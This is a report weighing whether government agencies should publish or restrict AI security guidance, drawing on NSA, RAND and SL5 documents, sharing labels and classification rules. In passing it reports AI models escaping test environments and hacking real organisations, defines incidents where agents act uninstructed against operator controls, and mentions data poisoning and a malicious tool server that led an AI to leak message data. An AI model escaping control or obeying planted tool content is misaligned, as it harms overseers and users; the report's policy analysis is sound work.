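# Publishing or restricting government AI security guidance

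## What AI security guidance contains and who may read it

AI security guidance is official advice on protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. Cybersecurity agencies, intelligence services and standards bodies write it for companies that build AI models and organisations that run them, and it is usually voluntary. A typical document lists measures to take and some of the reasons for them, and a smaller number of documents also describe weaknesses their authors know about.

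An agency with AI security guidance must decide who gets it. If the agency publishes the guidance, every AI developer can read it, but so can anyone who wants to break into a developer's systems. Sending it only to chosen recipients makes it harder to get for attackers, but also for developers the agency left off its list. The better choice depends on attacker gain, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that a disclosure causes, and defender uptake, which is the share of organisations that adopt a measure because the guidance reached them. Both can vary from one sentence of a document to the next. This is an old problem in computer security, and US agencies faced it again in December 2026 with a warning about encryption.

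### What needs protecting, and from whom

Most of the worry is about model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, calls weights "a particularly critical component to protect" because they are the product of large amounts of computing power, collected data and improvements to the training method.

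An algorithmic insight, such as a cheaper way to train a model of a given quality, is worth stealing separately because the thief can apply it to the next model as well as the current one, and an employee can carry it out of a company in memory. Attackers may want to alter training data as well as copy it, since a few planted examples can teach a model hidden behaviour. An intruder in a test environment, the isolated computer system in which developers try out new models, may reach a model that nobody has released. Models can also get out of these environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others did so and hacked real organisations.

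Attackers differ in what they want and what they already know. Criminals want money and can move on to an easier target. Insiders have legitimate access and know their employer's systems, so withholding a document from the public does little to hide its local details from them. State intelligence services can spend years on one company, recruit its staff and tamper with its equipment. The NSA mainly has states in mind. It writes in *Super Intelligence Security Center*, a web page about its AI security work, that adversaries are already using and testing tools against AI systems for military and economic advantage.

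### Four kinds of content

Suppose an agency wants AI companies to limit who can copy model weights. Its full advice might contain four kinds of content. The wording here is invented.

| Kind of content | How it might read |
|---|---|
| Recommended measure | "Require two authorised people to approve every transfer of model weights out of storage." |
| Threat intelligence | "Last spring a foreign intelligence service offered money to storage administrators at two AI companies." |
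| Remaining weakness | "The two-person rule often leaves out backups, which a single administrator can still copy." |
| Site configuration | "At this company eleven people can approve transfers, and the logs reach the security team six hours late." |

Publishing a recommendation for two-person control reveals very little to a thief. The thief would learn that a well-run company requires two approvals, which they would soon discover anyway. The measure is also already public, since the 2024 guidance recommends that only a set of privileged users have access to weights, under two-person control.

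The threat intelligence would not help anyone to break in. It might well persuade a developer to act, because it shows that what the precaution guards against happened twice last spring. But the foreign intelligence service would read it too, and would start looking for whoever had told the Americans. Disclosure would directly harm the agency's source and future intelligence, and only indirectly harm the companies.

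The description of the weakness is the part an attacker would most want. Defenders need it nearly as much, because a company that adopts the two-person rule but overlooks its backups will wrongly believe it is safe. Once companies have fixed their backups, the description is of little use to anyone, so the timing of a disclosure can matter as much as the decision to disclose.

Site configuration is useful only to the company it describes and to that company's attackers, so there is no defensive reason to publish it. It complicates the decision whether to publish only when it appears in the same document as other guidance, as it would in a report on a government visit to one developer.

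### The channels, from open to closed

Once an agency publishes a document, anyone can read it, including adversaries, and the agency cannot take it back. There are also several ways to share a document with fewer people.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of colour labels that suppliers of information use to tell recipients how widely they may share it. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of cybersecurity teams, maintains it. TLP:CLEAR, which replaced TLP:WHITE in 2022, allows unlimited sharing, and agencies put it on documents they publish. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a sector or with affiliated organisations, but "never through public channels", in the words of *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) describes the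 narrower labels. Recipients of TLP:AMBER information may share it with people who need to know inside their own organisation and with those who depend on them for security information. TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the recipient's organisation, and TLP:RED limits it to the parties to the original exchange unless they get explicit permission.

These boundaries can be broad. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* allows a community to include every cybersecurity practitioner in a country, and an organisation to include the whole membership of an information-sharing association. Clients who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation count as recipients of AMBER material by default, so that they can protect themselves. A developer that buys such services from its cloud provider could therefore receive an AMBER warning from that provider rather than from an agency. The labels also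 rely on trust, since TLP "is not legally binding", as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes. A recipient who leaks material may risk little more than removal from the distribution list.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the US government's category for unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. Executive Order 13556 created it in 2010 to replace various agency labels such as "For Official Use Only" (FOUO). A reader needs no security clearance, only a lawful government purpose, which in practice favours officials and contractors. Agencies can narrow the audience further, for instance by excluding foreign citizens. Contractors who hold CUI are usually bound by contract to protect it, so the label is more enforceable than a TLP colour.

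The titles of restricted guidance of roughly this sort are easy to find. The NSA lists five documents in its online library that only holders of a Common Access Card can open. The US military issues this smart card to its personnel and some contractors. One of the documents is the FOUO version of a paper on website encryption certificates. Another covers the security of Amazon's S3 cloud storage, a commercial product that many people without the card also use. None of the five is about AI, but the NSA presents them as examples, not a full list.

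Classified release has the strictest conditions. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, set three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read classified material, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. The government decides whether to grant a clearance after investigating matters such as the person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record. A government agency or cleared contractor must sponsor the applicant, who must be a US citizen, with narrow exceptions. A company also needs a facility clearance to keep classified documents on its premises.

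Under these rules, an agency that wants to warn a developer's head of security may find that this person cannot legally read the warning, or can read it but cannot pass it on to the engineers who would have to act on it.

The order from open to closed reflects legal strictness, and stricter rules do not always mean fewer readers. A TLP:RED briefing may reach three engineers, while a Secret report on a government network may have thousands of cleared readers. For most purposes, though, three categories are enough: public release, restricted release (unclassified material that goes only to named or approved recipients) and classified release. An agency can also combine them in a split release, publishing the recommended measures while restricting or classifying the threat intelligence, weaknesses or methods behind them.

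### The agencies and their new names

The NSA collects foreign intelligence from communications and protects the US government's most sensitive computer systems. This combination gives it knowledge of attackers that few other publishers of security guidance have, but also a reason to withhold some of it. Its Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) handles its AI security work and develops security practices with industry, universities and the intelligence agencies.

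CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. Its standing in AI policy is uncertain. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CISA had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and guidelines, houses the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is meant to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that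 could threaten national security, such as hacking or making chemical weapons. Developers can work with CAISSI without access to classified information.

The words "super intelligence" in these names are recent. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in the executive branch's websites, reports and other documents, but not in statutes (summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that the order defines the new term as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence, so it covers ordinary AI systems as well as the most advanced ones. The SISC was previously the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, and CAISSI was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had itself replaced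 the US AI Safety Institute, a change announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

### What the NSA has already published

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* came out on 15 April 2024 and was the first guidance from the NSA's AI centre, then about seven months old. The NSA co-wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2024) said in its press release that the guidance was intended for owners of National Security Systems (the government's most sensitive networks) and companies in the Defense Industrial Base (the military's suppliers), but that it applied to anyone bringing AI into a managed environment. The document is for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else, so frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models,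 are not its main audience, although they could use much of it.

Its eleven pages consist almost entirely of recommended measures, such as encrypting weights and keeping the keys in dedicated hardware, isolating the storage in a highly restricted zone, disabling unneeded hardware communication functions, and watching user behaviour for signs of an insider. Some measures are demanding, such as protection against "emanation", the signals that equipment gives off as it runs, which makes sense mainly against a well-funded attacker. But the agencies don't name a hostile state, describe an actual theft or say how many people should have access to weights, and they leave most of the design work to security engineers.

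The NSA's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), released on 20 May, goes much further. MCP is a widely used protocol through which AI systems exchange requests and data with outside tools, such as a calendar or a code repository. The NSA wrote the sheet for organisations that adopt MCP in production or for high-stakes work. It explains where the protocol leaves security to the implementer. Authorisation is optional, for example, and many implementations keep poor logs or none. It then describes attacks, including a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted WhatsApp tool and got the AI system to expose message data without the user's approval. Its recommendations name specific scanning tools and operating-system features.

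The NSA's sheet is good evidence that the agency will gather and explain known weaknesses in public. All 25 of its references are to public material, mostly technical documentation and the work of outside researchers, and the one software flaw it identifies by catalogue number already had a fix. An attacker could have collected all of this without the NSA, though with more effort. The sheet is therefore little evidence of what the agency does with a weakness that only its own staff have found.

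The third document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), appeared in October 2026, after that summer's escapes from test environments. CAISSI, the SISC and CISA wrote it for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It carries the TLP:CLEAR label. Its main audience is frontier developers, but the NSA (2026) also recommended it to defence suppliers and to people who protect National Security Systems.

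The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, unless an outside attacker manipulated the agent into acting. Ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Broadly, developers should give agents no more access than a task needs, monitor them, be able to stop them quickly, keep evidence, and tell the government and the public what happened. Johnson called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, but it consists of short instructions with references to existing standards and leaves the details of implementation to the developer. The agencies also publicly acknowledge that some work is unfinished, including how to score the severity of an incident.

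None of the three documents gives comparable treatment to theft by a hostile state. They include advice on protecting model weights, most of it in the 2024 document, but don't describe how a foreign intelligence service would steal them from a frontier developer. In Section 6601 of a December 2025 law, Congress separately required the NSA to write guidance on that problem.

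## The case for publishing

Published work already covers much of the subject that Congress assigned to the NSA. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, describes how thieves, including hostile states, might steal a frontier model's weights and what a developer would need to stop them. It is the best example of how detailed a public document on this subject can be, and people who favour publication have since drawn heavily on it.

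### What RAND put in print

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, and reviewed academic, commercial and government literature. From these sources it compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer intrusion, which includes running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system. The other five are covert access to data or networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, human intelligence (including bribery and extortion), and weaknesses specific to AI. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. In a few cases where there was no public evidence, RAND relied on several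 experts' word that an attack had happened.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND defined one security level (SL) for each class. It first put each defensive measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack that measure defends against, then adjusted these placements in further rounds with the experts. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

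| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper limit of one operation | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication for sensitive accounts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
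| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Outside production use, weights stay on a completely isolated network |

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach security level 5 (SL5), and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

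In July 2026 RAND extended the method to algorithmic insights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on 20 experts and identified 44 vectors, six of them specific to insights, in the same nine categories. Their five "insight security levels" supplement the levels for weights. The advice differs from that for weights because a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, whereas insights are scattered across documents, messages and people. The main principle is therefore compartmentalisation, or limiting how many people and places hold a complete insight. At the top two levels this could restrict researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave developers to decide which insights justify such restrictions.

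RAND's reports are good evidence that detailed security guidance can be published. They are weaker evidence that the NSA could safely add information only it has, because RAND is not an intelligence agency and had no informants or intercepts of its own to protect.

### Outside experts find errors

In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Designers who accept Kerckhoffs's principle have little to lose by showing their work to strangers, who may find a mistake before an enemy does.

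The US government tried both secrecy and openness when developing encryption in the 1990s. Smid (2021), who was responsible for the later, open project at NIST, describes both in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. In 1993 the government announced SKIPJACK, a classified cipher inside a chip that would let officials with a court order recover the contents of messages. Academics objected that they could not examine the cipher, so the government chose five experts to review it. They reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a security failure in the protocol for recovering keys. Smid asks whether a larger community might have caught it at the design stage.

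Blaze's finding is weaker evidence against closed review than it first appears, because the five experts seem to have been right about the cipher. When the government published SKIPJACK in 1998, cryptographers considered it strong for its key length. But the government had asked the experts about the cipher, and Blaze's flaw was in the system around it. Outsiders can examine whatever they like, including parts the agency did not think to have reviewed.

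NIST held an open competition to choose its next cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It had only a small cryptography staff and no money to pay for outside research, so it offered the winner the honour of selection and invited everyone else to attack the entries. By August 1998 it had accepted 15 candidates from around the world. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) records that over the next eight months NIST received 28 papers, 56 sets of public comments and major attacks on five of the candidates. NIST confirmed the attacks on two of these and a weakness in a third, and none of the five reached the final. After a second public round, which its *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* calls very intense, NIST chose Rijndael, the entry of Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

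Security guidance is harder for outsiders to test than a cipher, however. Anyone can attack a cipher at a desk, and others can check whether the attack works. Judging whether two-person control would stop a foreign intelligence service requires knowing something about what that service does, and most outsiders don't. Publication also doesn't guarantee attention. The AES competition had a prize that cryptographers badly wanted, yet Nechvatal and colleagues note that nobody sent in security comments on some candidates. An agency's information sheet on AI might attract no careful readers.

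Publishing guidance lets developers and their suppliers help correct it. Many errors in guidance are about engineering, where they often know more than an intelligence agency. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level into specific requirements. Its contributors include a former NSA cybersecurity director and security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The first draft came out in March 2026 with a list of open questions and a request for evidence that might change the requirements. One question is whether encrypted long-distance links between data centres can withstand a state attacker. If they can't, large transfers would have to travel on physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites. Engineers who run such training can contribute at least as much to answering this question as intelligence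 officers can. Thiergart and colleagues also admit that some of their uncertainty comes from limited access to information, which public comment can do little to fix.

Outsiders can catch smaller mistakes too. RAND's SL5 measures include an enclosure that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for cryptographic hardware that has only four levels. RAND's experts and peer reviewers missed the error, but any reader who knows the standard can correct it.

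Kerckhoffs's principle covers only the design of a defence. It supports publishing a rule that two people must approve every transfer of weights, but not the fact that most companies' backups bypass the rule, because disclosing an unpatched weakness is like leaking a key that the defender cannot yet replace. One company's list of approvers is also closer to the key than to the design. RAND draws a similar line. At SL4, it tells developers to treat details of their own weight security as sensitive and to run some monitoring systems that most of their employees cannot see.

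The US government publishes some of the standards it uses to protect its own secrets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes construction standards for the rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence, and the SL5 draft borrows from those standards.

### Publication reaches people whom no list includes

An attacker who cannot get into an AI company may get in through one of its suppliers. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's first report, gives the example of SolarWinds in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Attackers, probably a Russian espionage group, subverted the software company's update mechanism, gained hidden access to 18,000 organisations and chose more than 200 to infiltrate further. Nevo concludes that a company's security standards have to cover every organisation with access to its systems.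 At SL3, RAND wants developers to secure the full supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners".

Guidance sent only to an agency's list of frontier developers would not go to the firms that service their air conditioning. It would probably also miss the volunteers who maintain open-source software used in AI training, although the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even weak attackers could compromise such software. Chip designers are easier to identify, but they need the guidance early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in AI chips take years to develop, and that developers cannot influence a chip's design after the fact.

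Start-ups and universities are also hard to list because nobody knows which of them will matter in three years. Foreign companies present a legal problem, since few of their security staff could get an American clearance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies on severe AI risks, including Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

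Public documents also let people build on each other's work without asking permission. RAND took some of its requirements from CISA, NIST and the federal programme for approving cloud services, and it refers readers to the UK National Cyber Security Centre for advice on insiders. Thiergart and colleagues then wrote their draft as additions to NIST's public catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue could see what was new. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that more than 50 participants, including data centre operators and chip providers, have joined the effort. If the source material had been restricted, someone would have had to approve each of these steps and each new participant.

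Instead of publishing, an agency could share guidance with a longer list of recipients. A TLP:GREEN community can include most of the people just mentioned and still keep the text off the open internet. This would work for a warning that is useful for a few weeks. It works less well for lasting guidance, because recipients may not quote TLP:GREEN material in a public standard or in an open-source project's documentation. A longer list also increases the chance that a recipient will leak the text to an adversary, and it still excludes anyone the agency doesn't know about. It would be better than publishing only if it kept the text from attackers for long enough to matter.

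### A public text gives everyone the same baseline

RAND published mainly to give policymakers a way to discuss with companies how particular measures translate into actual security. By 2024 several AI companies had promised to match their security to the risks of their models, but outsiders could not tell what a given promise would achieve. RAND accepted that companies must keep some of their plans private, but it worried about leaving security entirely to them, because an "idiosyncratic view of one security team" could affect far more people than the company's shareholders.

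RAND's security levels have given people a vocabulary for describing AI security. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, describes its security as "aligned with RAND SL2", according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on frontier companies, puts their security at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to hostile states. The law firm Hogan Lovells also goes through RAND's attack categories in *Picking AI’s brain*.

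Published guidance could also have more formal uses. Smid observes that companies and agencies that used a government-approved cipher could "assert due diligence" in protecting their data. By the same reasoning, an insurer could ask an AI developer which level it meets before setting a premium, and a customer could write that level into a contract. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could compare its conduct with the published advice, and legislators could cite the text in a statute. Most of these people would never see a restricted document, and a developer could fairly complain if a court judged it by advice it had never received.

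AES shows how widely a public baseline can be adopted. By 2020, according to NIST's *AES Overview*, a government programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations of the cipher against the published standard. This gave buyers of those products independent evidence that the cipher had been implemented correctly.

AI security is nowhere near this. "Aligned with" is a loose phrase, and AI Frontiers concludes that nobody can say exactly which level any frontier company has reached. RAND warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that a prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own needs. A baseline may also discourage companies from exceeding it. If insurers and customers check only for SL3, a security chief will have a harder time getting money for SL4.

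These drawbacks are real, but a secret standard would have most of them too. Publication at least lets a critic who doubts that a company meets SL2 point to a particular measure and ask for evidence. Writers of standards can also replace vague requirements with ones that an auditor can test. The SL5 draft, for example, calls for a physical limit on the bandwidth out of the area that holds the weights, which an auditor could measure. The auditor does not need to know which foreign service made the limit necessary, so the baseline argument supports publishing measures but gives little reason to publish the intelligence behind them.

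### Capable states probably know the methods already

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the most capable states may be years or even decades ahead of public knowledge in their top operations. Many defenders are well behind. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know of certain tools used by states, or assumed they could not work. Eight of RAND's 38 attack vectors are probably beyond criminals and insiders but open to leading states, so a company that has only worried about criminals might not have considered them. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

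If this is right, keeping an attack method secret hides it from the next company to be attacked, but not from the state that used it, and perhaps not from the victim. People inside the NSA have reasoned similarly about equipment. Steven Bellovin, an American computer scientist, recalls a former official at one of its centres telling him that staff there assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

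The difficulty with publishing is that a public catalogue of attacks also reaches criminals and less capable states, which may have more to learn from it than capable states do. AI could make this worse by helping them act on what they read. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo himself expects AI models to strengthen adversaries with fewer resources. Publishing could also reveal to a capable state that its targets have noticed a method it already knows.

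Defenders of publication can reply that knowing about a category of attack is far from being able to carry one out. RAND describes how intelligence services bribe employees and tamper with equipment, mostly using examples that were already public, and then spends many pages on how to stop them. Reading this does not give a criminal gang a billion dollars or a thousand trained people to carry out such attacks. Descriptions this general probably help attackers little and could help uninformed defenders a lot. The argument is much weaker for a specific unpatched flaw, because finding the flaw may be most of the attacker's work.

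The argument also depends heavily on the claim that attackers probably already know about the published attacks. RAND's experts disagreed most about what the strongest attackers can do, and this report discusses the evidence on what attackers already know later. In the few cases where RAND included an attack vector on its experts' word alone, publication revealed that people with inside knowledge believed the attack was real. That information helps developers decide what to defend against, but it also helps a second-rank intelligence service decide what to develop next.

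## The case for restricting

Hardly anyone argues in public that governments should keep all their AI security guidance secret. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, calls AI "a strategic asset vital to America's economic and national security", but the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, a bill he introduced with three other House members in June 2025, would have the NSA write a public version of its advice. Sensitive intelligence would go into a classified version, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

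Officials rarely explain why they withheld a particular document, so the best statements of the case for restricting come from the government's classification rules and from outsiders who work with security officials. The most detailed statement is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report on how the government could secure a national project to build AI far more capable than humans. Harris and Harris, who run the American consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers, and blacked out parts of the report.

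### Advice can reveal what the adviser knows

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify information about "intelligence sources or methods" if they can describe the damage to national security that could reasonably follow from disclosure. Threat intelligence often qualifies, and so can a recommended measure if it is unusual enough.

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that a foreign service can enter data centres through one manufacturer's cooling controllers, and then advises developers to replace those controllers. The foreign service knows that few people were aware of the technique, so it starts looking for the leak. The NSA may lose access to the service's messages, and with it any warning of the next technique.

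How much the foreign service learns depends on how likely the NSA was to give the same advice anyway. Suppose the service starts with a 5% estimate that the NSA has discovered its technique. Advice to use strong passwords would not change this estimate, because the NSA would give it whether or not it had discovered the technique. Now suppose the NSA would warn about the controllers with 90% probability if it had discovered the technique, and 5% if it had not. After seeing such a warning, the service should raise its estimate to about 49%, by Bayes' rule.

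Harris and Harris made an inference of this kind themselves in 2025. They suspected, based only on the US government's public statements, that someone had already broken RSA, a widely used encryption method, or that security agencies expected this to happen soon. They may well have been wrong, since concern about future quantum computers could explain the same statements. But a foreign intelligence service could make similar guesses and would have more ways to check them.

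An agency can usually avoid the problem by publishing the measure without the intelligence. When only a small part of a document is classified, the executive order requires officials to put that part in a separate addendum where practicable. The agency can also justify the measure with public evidence, as the NSA did throughout its sheet on the Model Context Protocol, or list it among many ordinary precautions.

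These methods don't work well when public evidence wouldn't justify a measure. A developer who finds an expensive, unexplained instruction among forty others will probably follow the cheaper ones first. A private briefing is better then, because officials can explain why the instruction matters. But public evidence is more than enough to justify most of the measures in the guidance published so far. Officials don't appear to have said publicly that any particular piece of AI guidance would have exposed a source, so it is hard to know how often a private briefing is needed for this reason.

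### Some repairs take years

The executive order also lets officials classify the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of installations and infrastructure that matter to national security. Software companies can often repair a flaw in weeks, but much of an AI data centre's protection is built into its hardware and buildings, which take longer to change.

In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who described a way to disable the $2 billion facility for $20,000 to $30,000. Its security lead thought recovery would take at least six months. Their report leaves out the method because people involved asked them not to share it.

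Harris and Harris also found many weaknesses that would take years to repair. Important components were on back order for years, and moving their production out of China would also take years. One security expert told them a developer would need at least 18 months to reach SL4, RAND's second-highest security level. Several experts thought SL5 would require new buildings. Anyone who obtained a full list of these weaknesses in 2025 could still have found it useful in 2027.

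However, the cheap attack on the data centre is a poor example of this. Simple add-ons would block its cheapest variants, and Harris and Harris put the cost of a fix at a few hundred thousand dollars. They also say that every widely cited assessment they knew of had overlooked the threat. Operators unaware of the threat will not buy the add-ons, so keeping it out of print may have left some facilities needlessly exposed.

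Supporters of restriction reply that officials can give operators the fix privately and publish it once most of them have installed it. This seems feasible for the largest data centres, since few companies run them, and it makes a good case for a short delay. The case is weaker when the fix requires a new building, because the delay is then very long and the people designing the next building need the information now. If officials cannot set an earlier date, the executive order tells them by default to mark information for declassification after ten years, which is a long time in an industry that replaces its chips every few years.

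### A patient state could rehearse

If public guidance recommends a particular device to limit how fast data can leave the weight store, a foreign intelligence service can buy one, build a copy of the whole setup, and spend two years looking for a way around it with no risk of the developer noticing. This argument is a reconstruction, since no official or named author appears to have made it publicly about AI guidance. Harris and Harris offer some support for it, reporting that the operators they interviewed agreed that nobody knows whether an attack works until they have used it on a real adversary. A service that cannot study the defences beforehand has to learn more by attacking the target itself, where a failed attempt may raise the alarm.

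By Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence that fails once a state has studied it was never good enough. A state can also study a defence without reading guidance, for example by recruiting an employee. And guidance usually describes what a defence should achieve, not how a given company built it.

But no real defence is perfect, so making an attack harder to prepare has some value. Surprise is most useful in monitoring, because an intruder who doesn't know what triggers an alarm has to be careful everywhere. RAND's advice to hide some monitoring from staff fits this reasoning. The risk that attackers will rehearse is therefore a good reason to keep detection methods and site configuration secret. It is a much weaker reason to hide a rule like two-person control, because a thief still has to deceive or recruit a second person, however long they have studied the rule.

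### Officials can brief the main targets directly

Publishing guidance is most useful for reaching people an agency cannot identify. Frontier developers are easy to identify, and the NSA already talks to them. Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes the agency as saying that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that at least three frontier companies had discussed their progress on the mathematics behind encryption with officials since the summer, and that this stayed secret for months. If a handful of companies own most of what a hostile state wants to steal, officials can give them in person any guidance that the NSA could publish on its website.

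Officials can also say more in a closed meeting than in published guidance. Harris and Harris argue that hostile states' methods are more advanced than companies can know. In their view, only the intelligence agencies, with help from industry experts, can estimate the real threat posed by the signals that equipment gives off. In a closed meeting, officials could describe this threat, and engineers could tell them whether a proposed remedy would interfere with model training.

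Harris and Harris also provide the best evidence against relying on briefings. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers. These small chips monitor a server's temperature and power, have privileged access to its hardware and keep running when the server is off. Harris and Harris expect that China is already targeting ASPEED, which officials would miss if they briefed only American AI developers.

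Outsiders also cannot easily tell who has been left out. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director discussed the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, so guidance sent to even a short list of recipients may leak.

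Supporters of briefings can reply that not every supplier needs to know the reasons. A developer that has heard about a threat can write the necessary precaution into its contracts without explaining why. This could work for a chip company that wants the business, but not for volunteers who maintain open-source software without a contract. The case for briefings is therefore strongest for intelligence about attacks on particular companies, because few people could use that intelligence.

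### Harmless details can add up

An agency can find every sentence of a document harmless and still reveal sensitive information by publishing it. William Webster, then director of the FBI, raised this concern in 1982 about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request US government records. He argued, as a federal appeals court recounts in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, that a requester could combine "seemingly innocuous information" with records from another release, or with personal knowledge, to learn about the bureau's sources. The FBI had tested this in an exercise called Operation Mosaic, and lawyers call the idea the mosaic theory.

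A planning application for an AI data centre might give the size of the building, and a job advertisement might name its access control system. If an agency then publishes a warning that this system's settings urgently need changing, an attacker knows where to go and what to try. Harris and Harris warn that municipal records and freedom of information requests could reveal such security details. They also randomised the length of the redacted passages in their report, presumably to stop readers guessing the missing words from the size of the gaps.

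The main objection to the mosaic theory is that it has no natural limit. Almost any fact might become dangerous when combined with another, so an agency that withheld every such fact would publish almost nothing. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, developed this criticism in a 2005 article (abstract in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*). He accepts that the theory is essentially valid but argues that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can falsify. An agency can refuse to show the other pieces because doing so would reveal them, and a critic cannot prove that there are none. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact, and adds that people usually offer it as an argument in disputes over secrecy.

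The executive order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items only if the combination reveals an additional association or relationship that the separate items don't reveal and that meets the normal standards for classification. An official therefore has to have a specific association or relationship in mind, and it isn't enough that somebody might one day find the details useful. But the official who wants secrecy also judges whether the test is met, which is why Pozen wanted courts to examine such claims more closely.

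The NSA evidently doesn't take the theory to its extreme, since its Model Context Protocol sheet compiles public material. AI tools that search and combine public records probably make each newly released detail more dangerous. But they also reduce the value of withholding a compilation of public material, because an attacker can easily use them to make one.

### Rival states can read the advice too

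Chinese AI companies also have model weights to protect, including from the NSA. Security advice that helps American developers could help Chinese developers keep out American spies, so an agency that collects foreign intelligence has a reason to keep its best defensive advice to itself.

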